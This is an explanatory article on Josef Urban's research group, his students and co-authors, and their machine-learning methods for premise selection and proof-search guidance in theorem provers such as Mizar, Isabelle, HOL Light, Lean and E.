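# Josef Urban's students and collaborators, and their influence on AI theorem proving

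## Who studied with Urban and who worked with him

Josef Urban is a Czech computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the use of programs to find and check logical proofs. Since 2003, Urban and a changing group of students and colleagues, most of them in Prague, Nijmegen and Innsbruck, have trained machine-learning programs on large collections of computer-checked mathematics and used the programs to find more proofs. According to the speaker's biography in EuroProofNet's workshop programme *Theorem Proving and Machine Learning in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Urban's systems have won several theorem-proving competitions, and the methods now help people verify mathematics and software by computer. Much of Urban's influence spread through these students and colleagues, several of whom also had second supervisors and projects of their own.

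### Proof assistants, provers and libraries

A proof assistant is a program in which people write proofs that the computer checks step by step. Examples include Mizar, which a team led by Andrzej Trybulec has developed since 1974, as well as Isabelle, HOL Light, HOL4, Coq (now Rocq) and Lean. The checking is reliable, but proofs take a long time to write because the author has to fill in steps that a textbook would skip. The Flyspeck project, for example, used HOL Light to verify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning*, Urban cited Hales's estimate that this verification took about 20 person-years.

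An automated theorem prover (ATP) takes axioms and a statement and searches for a proof on its own. Urban's group has mostly used E, SPASS and Vampire. These programs can chain thousands of inferences when there are few axioms. In 1996 Bill McCune's prover EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, this way. With thousands of axioms, the search tends to become unmanageable because each irrelevant axiom adds more possible next steps.

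A formal library is a large collection of definitions and checked proofs for one proof assistant. The Mizar team began its library in 1989, and by 2012 it held more than 50,000 theorems and 10,000 definitions, as Urban and Vyskočil report in *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012).

### The Mizar library as a set of problems

In early 2003 Urban released MPTP (Mizar Problems for Theorem Proving), which translates that library's theorems into first-order logic, the language of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists" that these provers take as input. It turns each theorem into a problem with premises and a conclusion to prove. An earlier project, ILF, had worked on importing Mizar but seems to have stopped before covering the whole library. Nobody had yet measured how well ATPs performed on a collection of this size.

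In Urban's first test, each problem came with the theorems and definitions that the human author had cited, so the prover only had to find the argument. ATPs proved 41% of about 30,000 theorems. That figure was unreliable because the translation had lost information. Among 27,449 problems, SPASS found 625 in which the conclusion did not follow from the premises, even though the theorems had checked proofs. Urban began rewriting the translation in 2005 and repeated the test on 12,529 theorems from articles that do not use Mizar's built-in arithmetic. E and SPASS together proved 39% of them within 20 seconds per problem, and no faulty problems turned up. By 2007, newer versions of both, together with Vampire, proved 61% with a 60-second limit.

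Someone proving a new theorem has no list of the right premises, so Urban also ran the test without one. A simple statistical learner called naive Bayes, trained on the library's earlier proofs, ranked the available facts by the symbols in the new statement, and the provers worked from the highest-ranked facts. They proved 2,408 of the 12,529 theorems, or 19%. In 329 of those proofs, the prover used fewer premises than the human author had.

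Urban and Vyskočil give an example from a later run over the whole library. The theorem is that if a sequence of complex numbers cₙ = aₙ + ibₙ converges, then aₙ and bₙ converge too, with lim aₙ = Re(lim cₙ) and lim bₙ = Im(lim cₙ). The Mizar author proved the two equations from the definition of a limit, finding a suitable n for each ε. The machine proof instead combines an earlier theorem, lim cₙ = lim aₙ + i lim bₙ, with the rules Re(a + ib) = a and Im(a + ib) = b.

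In most machine learning, a researcher would grade the learner by comparing its choice of premises with the human author's, and on this theorem it would have done badly. A prover allows a fairer test. If it finds a proof from the chosen premises, the choice was good, whatever the human did. (The translation has to be correct for this to work, which is one reason why the 625 false problems mattered.)

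### MaLARea: proving and learning in turn

Urban built MaLARea (Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning) on the idea that proofs found by machine can also serve as training material. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) dates the first experiments to 2005/6, while *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, 2014) puts the start of development in 2007. The early versions start with a batch of related problems, an overall time limit and an empty store of results.

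1. The system tidies the formulas, merges duplicates and describes each formula by a set of features. At first these were just the symbols in it. Later versions added the terms, and could treat all variables as one generic variable, so that formulas differing only in their variables still look alike. For two formulas with feature sets A and B, the Jaccard index |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| is one measure of similarity.
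2. For every conjecture still without a proof, the learner ranks the available facts by their likely usefulness, given the conjecture's features and the proofs in the store.
3. One or more ATPs attempt the conjecture from the top-ranked facts. The system varies how many facts they get and how much time.
4. A successful attempt yields a proof, and the system records which facts it used. A failed one may yield a countermodel, a finite structure in which the chosen facts hold and the conjecture does not, so those facts cannot be enough.
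5. The learner retrains on the larger store and the cycle goes back to step 2. It ends when every problem has a proof, when time runs out, or when the allowed combinations of fact count and time limit have stopped producing anything new.

From 2008, MaLARea also used countermodels to describe formulas. It tested which formulas are true in each countermodel and added the results to their features. This separates a formula from its negation, even though the two share nearly all their symbols.

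MaLARea won the Mizar category of CASC, the yearly ATP competition, in 2008. The organisers then cut the number of Mizar problems to 40 and stopped letting systems return to unsolved ones, which left MaLARea little to learn from, and it did not compete again until 2012. That year it solved 257 of 400 problems but lost credit for 17 of them because of a bug in how it delivered proofs, so it finished second to Vampire, which had 248. In 2013 it solved 239 of 750, against 135 for the second-placed system, a version of E.

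The 2013 win is better evidence for learned premise selection combined with good strategies than for many repeated rounds of proving and learning. Systems had to take the problems in order without going back, and the team had rewritten MaLARea with a simpler cycle of predicting, proving, and trimming the proof to its essential premises. They had also tuned 40 combinations of search strategy and premise ranking on earlier competition data. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues gave stronger evidence for repeated rounds in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023). They alternated proving and learning until they had millions of ATP proofs. Their system proves about 60% of the Mizar theorems when it must choose the premises itself, and 75% with the human author's premises. In 2013 Urban had put the first figure at 40%. Provers and learners both improved in the meantime, so the loop accounts for only part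 of the gain.

The same mechanism will also amplify a mistake in its input. In 2007 Urban ran MaLARea on problems from an early version of Sledgehammer, the tool that connects Isabelle to ATPs, and it quickly solved all of them, including some that should have been hard. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original developer, traced this to a deliberate simplification in how the export encoded types. The simplification had made the problems contradictory, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Once MaLARea had found the contradiction, it steered the provers towards it even on problems where an ordinary search would have missed it.

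### Students, researchers and co-authors

In *Scientific CV of Josef Urban, Ph.D*, Urban (2021) lists fourteen graduate students under his supervision or co-supervision and five researchers under his direct supervision. The table includes eight of them and two long-standing co-authors, Cezary Kaliszyk and Miroslav Olšák, who are on neither list. For students and co-authors, the period covers their joint papers with Urban. For researchers, it starts in the year he began supervising them. CTU is the Czech Technical University in Prague.

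| Name | Relation to Urban | Period | Main system | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kühlwein | Doctoral student, Nijmegen; also under Tom Heskes, Herman Geuvers and Evgeni Tsivtsivadze | 2011–2016 | MaSh, premise selection for Isabelle | Radboud University Nijmegen, as doctoral student |
| Zarathustra Goertzel | Doctoral student, CTU; also under Jan Jakubův | 2018–2023 | ENIGMA, learned guidance for the prover E | CTU, thesis of 2023 |
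| Lasse Blaauwbroek | Doctoral student, Nijmegen; also under Geuvers | 2020–2024 | Tactician, for Coq | Doctoral student, Nijmegen and Prague (2021) |
| Bartosz Piotrowski | Doctoral student, Warsaw; also under Henryk Michalewski | 2018–2023 | ATPBoost; a premise selector for Lean | IDEAS NCBR, Poland (2026) |
| Qingxiang Wang | Doctoral student, CTU and Innsbruck; also under Kaliszyk | 2018–2020 | Neural translation of mathematics into Mizar | Doctoral student, CTU and Innsbruck (2021) |
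| Jan Jakubův | Researcher | From 2015 | ENIGMA | CTU (2026) |
| Karel Chvalovský | Researcher | From 2017 | ENIGMA, neural versions | CTU (2023) |
| Thibault Gauthier | Researcher; co-author from 2016 | From 2018 | TacticToe, for HOL4 | AI4REASON and CTU (2026) |
| Cezary Kaliszyk | Co-author | From 2012 | HOL(y)Hammer, for HOL Light | University of Melbourne (2026) |
| Miroslav Olšák | Co-author | From 2018 | Neural encoding of formulas | University of Cambridge (2026) |

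In 2021, Urban listed the doctorates of Blaauwbroek, Piotrowski and Wang as "in progress". Kühlwein's entry has no such note, so that doctorate was presumably finished. Urban's institute at CTU, the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), includes Goertzel's thesis on learning to guide a prover's inferences in its publication list.

Urban shared the supervision of all five doctoral students, which matters when assigning credit. Heskes works on machine learning and Geuvers on type theory, the kind of logic behind Coq, so Kühlwein and Blaauwbroek had expert advice from elsewhere on one of the two fields they were combining. Kaliszyk co-supervised Wang and three others on Urban's list. Wang could equally be called Kaliszyk's student, and Kaliszyk himself is more a partner in Urban's work than a follower.

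Two of Urban's early students took their doctorates elsewhere. Kryštof Hoder, his master's student at Charles University in Prague, went to Manchester to work under Andrei Voronkov, a developer of Vampire. Ondřej Kunčar went to Munich to work under Tobias Nipkow, one of the main developers of Isabelle. Hoder and Voronkov published SInE, a method for choosing axioms without learning. Kühlwein, Urban and others then found that combining a SInE-style ranking with a learned one improved the provers' results by 10%, and the 2012 version of MaLARea used this combination.

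### Nijmegen, Prague and a yearly meeting

Urban was a postdoctoral researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen from September 2009 to August 2015. The Dutch research council NWO paid for most of this work through a project on wikis for formal proofs and two grants of EUR 205,000 each for learning and reasoning. One of these grants funded a doctoral position. Kühlwein did his doctorate during these years, and Urban and Kaliszyk wrote their first joint papers.

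In September 2015 Urban moved to CIIRC with a Consolidator grant of EUR 1.5 million from the European Research Council for a project called AI4REASON, which ran until October 2020. According to *Combining automated reasoning and machine learning for more robust AI*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aimed to prove automatically at least 50% more theorems in large verification efforts such as Flyspeck and seL4, an operating-system kernel. Urban began supervising Jakubův in 2015, Chvalovský in 2017 and Gauthier in 2018. From June 2017 the Czech education ministry and the EU's regional fund gave his team about EUR 5 million for a second project, AI&Reasoning. *The Tactician (extended version)*, by Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers (2020), acknowledges both grants and lists affiliations in both Prague and Nijmegen, so the older connection with Nijmegen continued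 after the move.

By 2020 the Prague group had 14 junior and senior researchers. It also collaborated with people outside Prague. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* lists Urban and six of the ten people in the table among its authors, whose addresses include Innsbruck and Paris.

People also kept in touch through a conference, Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving (AITP), which Urban co-founded in 2016. It has met every year since, usually in the Alpine villages of Obergurgl and Aussois. Speakers apply with a two-page abstract that does not count as a formal publication, which suits unfinished work. The call for AITP (2026) lists Kaliszyk, Urban and Georges Gonthier, who led a well-known formal proof in Coq, as organisers. Gauthier and Piotrowski sit on the programme committee, and Hales is one of its chairs. The confirmed participants also include Mario Carneiro, who works on Lean and Metamath,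 and Christian Szegedy, an early advocate of deep learning for theorem proving. A shared guest list shows little more than contact, but it makes it hard to argue that these communities were unaware of one another's work.

The name AI4REASON remained in use after the European project ended. According to AI4REASON's own account, Urban, Kaliszyk, Robert Veroff and Stephan Schulz, the author of the prover E, founded a nonprofit research institute with that name in Prague in September 2025, with Urban as director. A January 2026 paper lists Urban's affiliations as the institute and the University of Gothenburg. In April, fourteen years after their first joint paper, Urban and Kaliszyk published *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* with two other researchers (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026).

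## Choosing relevant lemmas: from Mizar to Isabelle and Lean

Premise selection means picking the few facts in a large formal library that are likely to help prove a new statement. Urban's naive Bayes experiment on Mizar was an early attempt at it. Irrelevant facts clutter a prover's search. They also take time to translate into the prover's logic, and smaller problems allow a more compact translation, as Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues explain in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL* (2016).

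Giving a prover too few facts is also a problem, because one missing lemma can make a proof impossible. Sledgehammer therefore calls the same prover several times with different numbers of facts. For instance, it gives SPASS between 50 and 1,000 facts, depending on the run.

### From a statement to a ranking

Learned selectors assume that theorems with similar statements tend to have similar proofs. To measure similarity, they reduce each statement to a set of features. *Machine-Learned Premise Selection for Lean* (Piotrowski, Fernández Mir and Ayers, 2023) gives the example of a theorem that if a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0, then a/b ≠ 0. Its simplest features are its symbols, such as division, zero and "not equal". Others pair a symbol with one of its arguments. Each feature also has a label showing whether it came from a hypothesis or the conclusion.

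A shared rare symbol is better evidence of similarity than a shared common one. If D is the set of known theorems and D_f the subset that contain feature f, the weight of f is

t(f) = (ln(|D| / |D_f|))².

The similarity of two theorems is the total weight of the features they share, divided by the total weight of all features that occur in either. For theorems x₁ and x₂ with feature sets f₁ and f₂, and with T(A) for the sum of the weights in a set A, this is

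M(x₁, x₂) = T(f₁ ∩ f₂) / (T(f₁) + T(f₂) − T(f₁ ∩ f₂)).

The subtraction prevents shared features from counting twice. With equal weights, the formula would reduce to the Jaccard index described earlier for MaLARea.

Suppose a library has 1,000 theorems and three of its features occur as follows.

| Feature | Theorems containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| prime | 10 | 21.21 |
| div | 100 | 5.30 |
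| mul | 500 | 0.48 |

A new goal has the features {mul, prime}. Compared with a known theorem {prime, div}, it scores 21.21 / 26.99, or about 0.79. Compared with {mul, div}, it scores 0.48 / 26.99, or about 0.02. Without weights both would score 1/3, since each shares one feature out of three with the goal. (The paper's notation could also mean squaring the fraction inside the logarithm. The weights would then be 9.21, 4.61 and 1.39, and the scores 0.61 and 0.09.)

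The nearest-neighbour method then takes the known theorems most similar to the goal (100 of them in the Lean experiments) and ranks facts by how often they occur in the proofs of those theorems. A lemma can therefore rank high even if it shares no symbols with the goal.

Such a ranking scores each fact separately, although a proof needs facts that work together. *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a neural network that instead picks facts one at a time and updates its internal state after each choice.

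### HOL Light and the Flyspeck library

A hammer is a tool that selects premises, sends the problem to automated theorem provers and turns their answer into a proof that the proof assistant accepts. Isabelle and Mizar had hammers by 2012, but HOL Light did not. Kaliszyk and Urban built one for HOL Light, later named HOL(y)Hammer, and tested it on the library developed for the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture (*Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck*, 2012).

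They tested the system on 14,185 theorems in order, letting it use only earlier theorems and their proofs for each one. It proved 39% of them within 30 seconds on a workstation with 14 processors. A combination of seven methods proved 50% when given the premises from the original HOL Light proofs. Better premise selection could therefore help the system prove more theorems, but many were too hard for the provers even with premises chosen by a human.

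In 2013 Kaliszyk and Urban improved the selector by weighting features by their frequency and letting closer neighbours count for more. *Stronger Automation for Flyspeck by Feature Weighting and Strategy Evolution* reports that the share of theorems proved rose from 39.0% to 45.5% with the same time and hardware. Search strategies tuned for E brought a smaller gain. This kind of feature weighting was also added to the Isabelle selector.

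### MePo and MaSh in Isabelle

Sledgehammer became fully operational in 2007 (Paulson, *Sledgehammer*, 2022) and already had a premise selector, MePo, which Paulson had designed with Jia Meng. MePo follows fixed rules and does not learn. It starts with the goal's symbols as its "known" symbols and gives each fact a score of roughly k/(k + u), where k is the number of known symbols in the fact and u the number of unknown ones. It selects the facts with the best scores, adds their symbols to the known ones and repeats. Hoder and Voronkov's SInE also starts from the goal's symbols and repeatedly adds facts whose rarest symbols it has already reached.

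MePo does badly when a useful lemma contains many symbols that the goal lacks. Blanchette and colleagues give an example from Paulson's verification of cryptographic protocols, the goal "used [] ⊆ used evs". A simple proof needs four lemmas, one of which states what "used []" means. MePo ranked that lemma 3,742nd, so no prover received it and Sledgehammer failed. The learned selector MaSh placed all four among its first 35 facts.

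MaSh began as joint work by Kühlwein and Jasmin Blanchette, one of Sledgehammer's main developers. In *Sledgehammer machine learning* (Blanchette, 2012), a message asking Isabelle developers to test MaSh, Blanchette introduced Kühlwein as "a Ph.D. student of Josef Urban". The message included a small demonstration on a lemma about reversing lists. E's proof used two facts, which the combined selector had ranked 4th and 11th out of 1,000. On a second run, after learning from that proof, the selector ranked them 1st and 5th. Repeating the same goal is an easy test, but it shows that the tool learned during ordinary use. Kühlwein, Blanchette and colleagues, including Kaliszyk and Urban, published the first full account in *MaSh* (2013).

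The later version combines two learning algorithms. The first is a nearest-neighbour method, modified so that each neighbour is itself a candidate and divides its vote among the facts in its proof, which keeps long proofs from dominating the ranking. The second, naive Bayes, estimates how likely a fact is to occur in the goal's proof. It assumes that features are independent, which is false but makes the calculation fast.

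For a given fact, let t be the number of known proofs that use it, and s_f the number of those in which the proved theorem has feature f. Call the features of the fact itself, and of all theorems proved with it, its associated features. With w(f) as the weight of a feature, here the plain logarithm ln(|D| / |D_f|), the score is

30 ln t + Σ₁ w(f) ln(5 s_f / t) + 0.2 Σ₂ w(f) ln(1 − (s_f − 1)/t) − 18 Σ₃ w(f).

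- Σ₁ runs over the goal's features that are associated with the fact.
- Σ₂ runs over associated features that the goal lacks, for which the penalty is light.
- Σ₃ runs over the goal's features that are not associated with the fact, for which the penalty is heavy.

The first term favours facts that many proofs use. Blanchette and colleagues found the four constants by experiment.

#### "Zero click" learning

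Much of the work on MaSh went into making it unobtrusive. The developers wanted existing users to benefit without installing anything, starting a server or changing how they worked, a goal they called "zero click". When a user calls Sledgehammer, MaSh usually takes a few hundred milliseconds to rank the facts. It processes large batches of new facts in the background, and if a prover succeeds, it learns from the proof immediately.

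Human proofs are plentiful but not always the best training material. They tend to use more facts than machine proofs, and some rely on induction, which first-order provers cannot handle. Earlier experiments by Urban's group had suggested that provers do better when the selector learns from proofs found by similar provers. Users can therefore run Sledgehammer for hours to find machine proofs of the theorems in their library, and MaSh then learns from these proofs instead of the human ones.

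A newly stated lemma poses a different problem because few proofs have used it yet, however useful it may be. MaSh partly compensates by favouring facts that appear near the goal in the text. A third selector, MeSh, gives equal weight to the rankings from MaSh and MePo. Blanchette and colleagues took this idea for Isabelle from earlier Mizar experiments by Kühlwein, Urban and others, which combined learning with SInE.

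#### How much MaSh helped

The main evaluation used 4,896 lemmas from six Isabelle developments, ranging from probability theory to a Java-like programming language. For each lemma, the selectors could learn only from what came before it. Four provers tried each lemma for 10 seconds, with 15 different numbers of facts. They proved 48.5% of the lemmas with MePo's selections and 60.3% with MaSh's naive Bayes selections. MeSh did about as well as MaSh, and all the selectors together reached 66.1%.

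MaSh also needed fewer facts. Its best result for a fixed number of facts was 48.2%, with 181, whereas MePo's was 38.9%, with 724.

The advantage was smaller on Judgment Day, an older set of 1,230 goals from seven Isabelle theories. Six provers, running in parallel for 30 seconds, solved 801 goals with MePo, 885 with MaSh and 919 with MeSh. Individually, E and Vampire did slightly worse with MaSh than with MePo. The developers had tuned MePo on this benchmark for years, which may explain part of the difference. Many of the goals were also intermediate steps in longer proofs, and these steps depend on local facts for which MaSh had little training data.

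A trial with the team verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel was less conclusive. Between September 2013 and June 2014, Sledgehammer logged its use on 23 people's machines. It succeeded on 38% of goals for those using MeSh and 33% for those using MePo, but the users had chosen their own selector and worked on different goals. The trial was more useful for finding performance problems. MaSh at first took 120 seconds to select from almost 59,000 loaded facts, and improvements to the code cut this to 12.5 seconds.

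#### MaSh as part of Isabelle

In June 2014 the developers turned MaSh on by default. The announcement, *enabled MaSh by default*, credits Kaliszyk with rewriting the learning engine in Standard ML, the language most of Isabelle is written in. The rewrite removed the need for a separate Python program, which had caused many of the reliability problems in the seL4 trial.

MeSh was still the default in March 2025, according to the Sledgehammer manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025). Sledgehammer uses MePo alone only in the optional mode that automatically tries every new theorem for a few seconds. Makarius (2026), in *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026*, lists several Sledgehammer changes up to October 2026, but none that mentions the selector.

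This is the clearest case of Urban's influence outside his own group. One of his doctoral students and a close collaborator helped write a component that Isabelle users run by default, often without knowing it. But the initiative came partly from others. In their acknowledgements, Blanchette and colleagues thank Nipkow and Paulson for encouraging them "for years" to bring machine learning into Sledgehammer. Half of MeSh's ranking still comes from Meng and Paulson's method.

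The Prague group in turn used Isabelle's library. Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues (2022) exported problems from 1,902 Isabelle theory files for a version of ENIGMA, their system for guiding the E prover's search.

### A random forest for Lean

Piotrowski, another of Urban's doctoral students, had first worked on Mizar problems. ATPBoost, which Piotrowski and Urban introduced in 2018, uses boosted decision trees to judge whether a premise is relevant to a theorem, and retrains them on the proofs that ATPs find. Piotrowski's 2023 project with Ramon Fernández Mir and Edward Ayers instead aimed to suggest lemmas to a person writing a proof in Lean, quickly and without any outside program.

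The nearest-neighbour method was too slow for this because it compares the goal with every known theorem, so the team also wrote a random forest, a collection of decision trees, directly in Lean. At each branch, a tree tests whether the goal has a particular feature. The goal eventually reaches a leaf that holds similar training theorems, and the premises from their proofs become that tree's vote. The forest combines the votes of 300 trees, each trained on a random part of the data, into a ranking.

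The team trained on 2,436 modules of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and tested on the 592 modules that no other module depends on. This is similar to a user adding new material to the library. If the author's proof used n premises, the Cover score is the share of them that appear among the first n suggestions. A looser version, Cover₊, uses the first n + 10.

With only the premises that authors had written out in their proofs, the forest had an average Cover of 0.29, against 0.25 for nearest neighbours. Both scored 0.36 on Cover₊. The difference in speed was clearer, at 0.28 seconds per prediction for the forest and 5.65 for nearest neighbours. Symbols and neighbouring pairs together gave the best results overall. Adding chains of three symbols made the forest worse, probably because it overfitted the training data.

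Because these scores compare the suggestions with the author's own premises, they somewhat understate the tool's usefulness. The interactive tool provides a more direct check by trying each suggested lemma in several ways, such as applying it directly or using it to rewrite the goal, and showing the user which attempts make progress. However, Piotrowski and colleagues did not measure how many theorems an ATP could prove from the suggestions. They designed the forest to keep learning from a user's new theorems, but had not yet tested that feature.

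### LeanHammer

Lean had no general hammer until Zhu, Clune and colleagues introduced LeanHammer in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025). They name earlier hammers for Isabelle, HOL, Mizar, Rocq and Metamath, and Kaliszyk or Urban was an author of all the non-Isabelle ones.

LeanHammer's selector, LeanPremise, uses a small language model in place of hand-made features. The model turns the current goal and each available premise into vectors, and LeanPremise ranks the premises by how similar their vectors' directions are to the goal's. Each training example contains a goal, a premise from its proof, and a set of other premises, and the model learns to place the premise from the proof closer to the goal. The training data include lemmas that Lean's automation used but the proof's author did not name, because a hammer may need those too.

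Aesop, a search tool inside Lean, tries to apply the selected premises directly, and a translator passes them to the ATP Zipperposition. If Zipperposition finds a proof, a tool called Duper uses the same premises to rebuild it in Lean.

Zhu and colleagues tested several selectors on 500 mathlib theorems that they had kept out of LeanPremise's training data. One of the comparison systems was ReProver, a neural prover for Lean whose selector looks for premises for the next proof step. In the last column, a theorem counts as proved if any of four configurations of the hammer succeeded.

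| Selector | Required premises found in first 32 | Proved, full hammer | Proved, any configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Piotrowski's random forest | 22.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| ReProver | 38.7% | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| MePo | 42.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise, largest model | 72.7% | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Premises from the human proof | – | 41.0% | 43.0% |

The random forest's result is weak evidence. Its software failed on about 300 of the 500 theorems, with some attempts using more than 30 GB of memory, so the figures cover only the remaining 200 or so. The forest had also been trained on the test theorems, which should have improved its results. The failures show that the 2023 program was hard to use with a newer and larger mathlib, but not how well a repaired version would rank premises.

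The comparison with MePo is sounder. LeanPremise found far more of the required premises than MePo but proved only about a fifth more theorems. The two also succeeded on different theorems, and together they proved 37.6%. Learned and hand-made selectors complemented each other in Isabelle too. Even with the premises the human author used, the hammer proved only 43.0%, so much of the remaining difficulty lies in translation and proof search.

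Urban's group influenced LeanHammer less directly than it influenced MaSh. Zhu and colleagues say they extended the selection methods of LeanDojo, the project behind ReProver, and of Magnushammer, a neural selector for Isabelle. But LeanHammer's training method came from general research on neural networks. Piotrowski and Albert Jiang were two of Magnushammer's ten authors, and Jiang also co-supervised the work on LeanHammer. Blanchette commented on a draft of the LeanHammer paper. Kim Morrison wrote the MePo selector in Lean's core software, based on earlier work by Meng and Paulson.

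## Guiding the search for a proof

A prover often fails to find a proof even when given the premises a human author used, as the LeanHammer tests showed. Urban's group therefore also trained models to guide the search itself, mainly in ENIGMA, its system for the prover E.

### How a prover picks its next clause

To prove a statement, E and Vampire assume that it is false, rewrite this assumption and the axioms as clauses, and try to derive a contradiction. A clause is a list of simple statements joined by "or", such as "x is not even, or x + 2 is even". Together with "0 is even", this clause yields "2 is even".

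The prover keeps a set of processed clauses, which is empty at first, and a set of waiting clauses. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks one waiting clause.
2. It simplifies this clause with the help of the processed ones, and drops it if it adds nothing new.
3. It combines the clause with the processed clauses in every way its rules allow.
4. It adds the results to the waiting clauses and moves the picked clause to the processed ones.

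Because the prover tries to combine each new clause with all the processed ones, the number of results tends to grow with the square of the number of steps, and many of them are useless. In the example, the prover could derive "4 is even", "6 is even" and so on forever. Provers that don't use learning usually alternate between picking the oldest waiting clause and the shortest.

### The first ENIGMA

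ENIGMA lets a trained model make some or all of these picks. When E finds a proof, the picked clauses that appear in it become positive examples, and the other picked clauses become negative ones. Clauses that E generated but never picked do not count as examples.

Jakubův and Urban (2017), in *ENIGMA*, described each clause by its chains of three nested symbols. The formula P(f(a, b)), for instance, contains the chains P–f–a and P–f–b. A linear model multiplies the count of each chain by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the model classes the clause as useful. E then gives the clause the score

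γ × (number of symbols) + 1 if useful, or + 10 if not,

and picks the lowest score first. With γ = 0.2, a "useful" clause of 40 symbols scores 9, so it comes before a "useless" clause of 10 symbols, which scores 12.

The test set was 200 algebra problems from the 2016 CASC competition, with 180 seconds for each. E solved 22 with its original strategy and 41 with the best of 17 guided settings. That setting was picked by its results on these same problems, so 41 is a somewhat optimistic figure, but E solved at least 31 with 12 of the 17 settings. With the three that ignored clause length (γ = 0), it solved only 16 to 18, fewer than with its original strategy.

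Accuracy was a poor measure of the model. Only 3% of the training examples were positive, so a model could be 97% accurate by labelling every clause useless. One model with an accuracy of about 98% recognised 12.5% of the positive examples. Jakubův and Urban then repeated each positive example ten times in the training data. Overall accuracy fell to 93%, but the new model recognised 81.8% of the positive examples and helped E solve five more problems.

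### Stronger models and their cost

In *ENIGMA-NG* (2019), Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues replaced the linear model with boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They also tried a neural network that computes a vector for a clause from the vectors for its parts, just as it computes the vector for f(a, b) from those for a and b. The network removed the need to choose features by hand.

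E has to evaluate the clauses it generates, often many thousands, so a slow model leaves time for fewer steps. If the clauses it selects are only slightly better, E will prove less than it would without the model. In *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, Jakubův and Urban (2019) measured this trade-off on 57,880 Mizar problems, using the human author's premises and a 10-second limit. The unguided strategy proved 14,933 of the problems.

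| Maximum tree depth | Clauses generated per second | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5,666 | 23,753 |
| 12 | 4,677 | 24,701 |
| 16 | 3,936 | 25,397 |

The deepest trees slowed E by 31% compared with the shallowest, but their better selections outweighed the slowdown. The best result was 70% above that of the unguided strategy. The training proofs came from these same problems, so the result does not measure performance on unseen problems.

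In the runs in the table, the model made about half of the picks and E's usual rules made the rest, which limits the damage from a bad model. After the first round of training, this mixture proved 20,366 problems, compared with 16,574 for the model alone.

Goertzel's *ENIGMAWatch* (2019), written with Jakubův and Urban, compares the current search with earlier proofs and gives the model this information about the search's progress. Goertzel also worked on a later addition, parental guidance, which uses a fast model that examines only the parents of a new clause. If the parents look like a poor match, E puts the clause in a "freezer" and takes it out only when no other clauses are left, so a wrong prediction can delay a proof but does not rule it out.

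Olšák contributed a graph neural network that ignores symbol names, and *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) brought it into ENIGMA. The network represents a problem as a graph, with nodes for clauses, terms and symbols. Each node has a vector, which is updated over several rounds using its neighbours' vectors. A symbol's vector then depends on how the problem uses the symbol, so the network can handle a newly defined operation that behaves like addition.

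Jakubův and colleagues tested this on 13,370 theorems from 242 Mizar articles that were newer than the training data. More than half of the theorems contained new terms. Given 120 seconds and the premises the human author used, ENIGMA proved 5,934 of them, 58% more than the 3,751 that standard E proved. On the old library, its lead was 56%.

The graph network is slow, so the team put faster filters in front of it. In one example, E had to prove that the closure of the rational numbers between a and b is the interval [a, b]. E generated about 400,000 clauses. Parental guidance froze 133,869 of them, a check for redundant clauses removed 83,871, and a decision-tree model rejected 64,364. The graph network evaluated the remaining 125,489 in 176 batches, and E found a 359-step proof.

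### How much guidance added on Mizar and Isabelle

The 2023 hammer for Mizar combined 95 short runs with a total limit of 420 seconds. It proved 58.4% of 2,896 theorems that the team had kept aside for the final test. Kaliszyk and Urban's *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40* (2013) had reported 40.6% with the same total time, though on older hardware.

Much of this rise came from better premise selection. Jakubův and colleagues tested several provers with the same new premise selectors on a separate set of 2,896 theorems, with a limit of 420 seconds per theorem.

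| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| E, standard settings | 49.4% |
| Vampire, competition settings | 53.0% |
| E, automatically tuned strategies | 54.6% |
| ENIGMA with decision trees | 55.6% |
| ENIGMA with the graph network | 57.7% |

Even standard E was well ahead of the 2013 result. Learned guidance scored about eight percentage points higher than standard E, but only three points higher than tuned strategies. The team chose each prover's best combination of runs using these same theorems, so all five figures are a little too high.

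The 75% figure for proofs with the human author's premises, by contrast, counts every theorem that any system proved in experiments lasting more than a year, and some of the runs used premises chosen by machine. The strongest single version of ENIGMA proved 56.4% of unseen theorems in 30 seconds when given the human author's premises.

Goertzel, Jakubův and colleagues reported a similar overlap between guidance and premise selection in *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022). They tested four provers on 13,818 unseen Sledgehammer problems with a 15-second limit. One of the provers, cvc5, is an SMT solver, which has built-in methods for arithmetic and some other theories.

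| Prover | Proved with MePo's facts | Proved with facts chosen by a graph network |
|---|---|---|
| E | 5,903 | 7,066 |
| Vampire | 6,454 | 7,118 |
| cvc5 | 7,051 | 7,372 |
| ENIGMA | 7,139 | 7,395 |

ENIGMA, using facts selected by the network, proved 25% more problems than E did using facts selected by MePo. But E itself proved 20% more when it switched to the network's selection, and ENIGMA's lead over E with the same facts was under 5%. ENIGMA proved only 23 more problems than cvc5. A guided prover can learn to ignore irrelevant facts, so a good premise selector helps it less.

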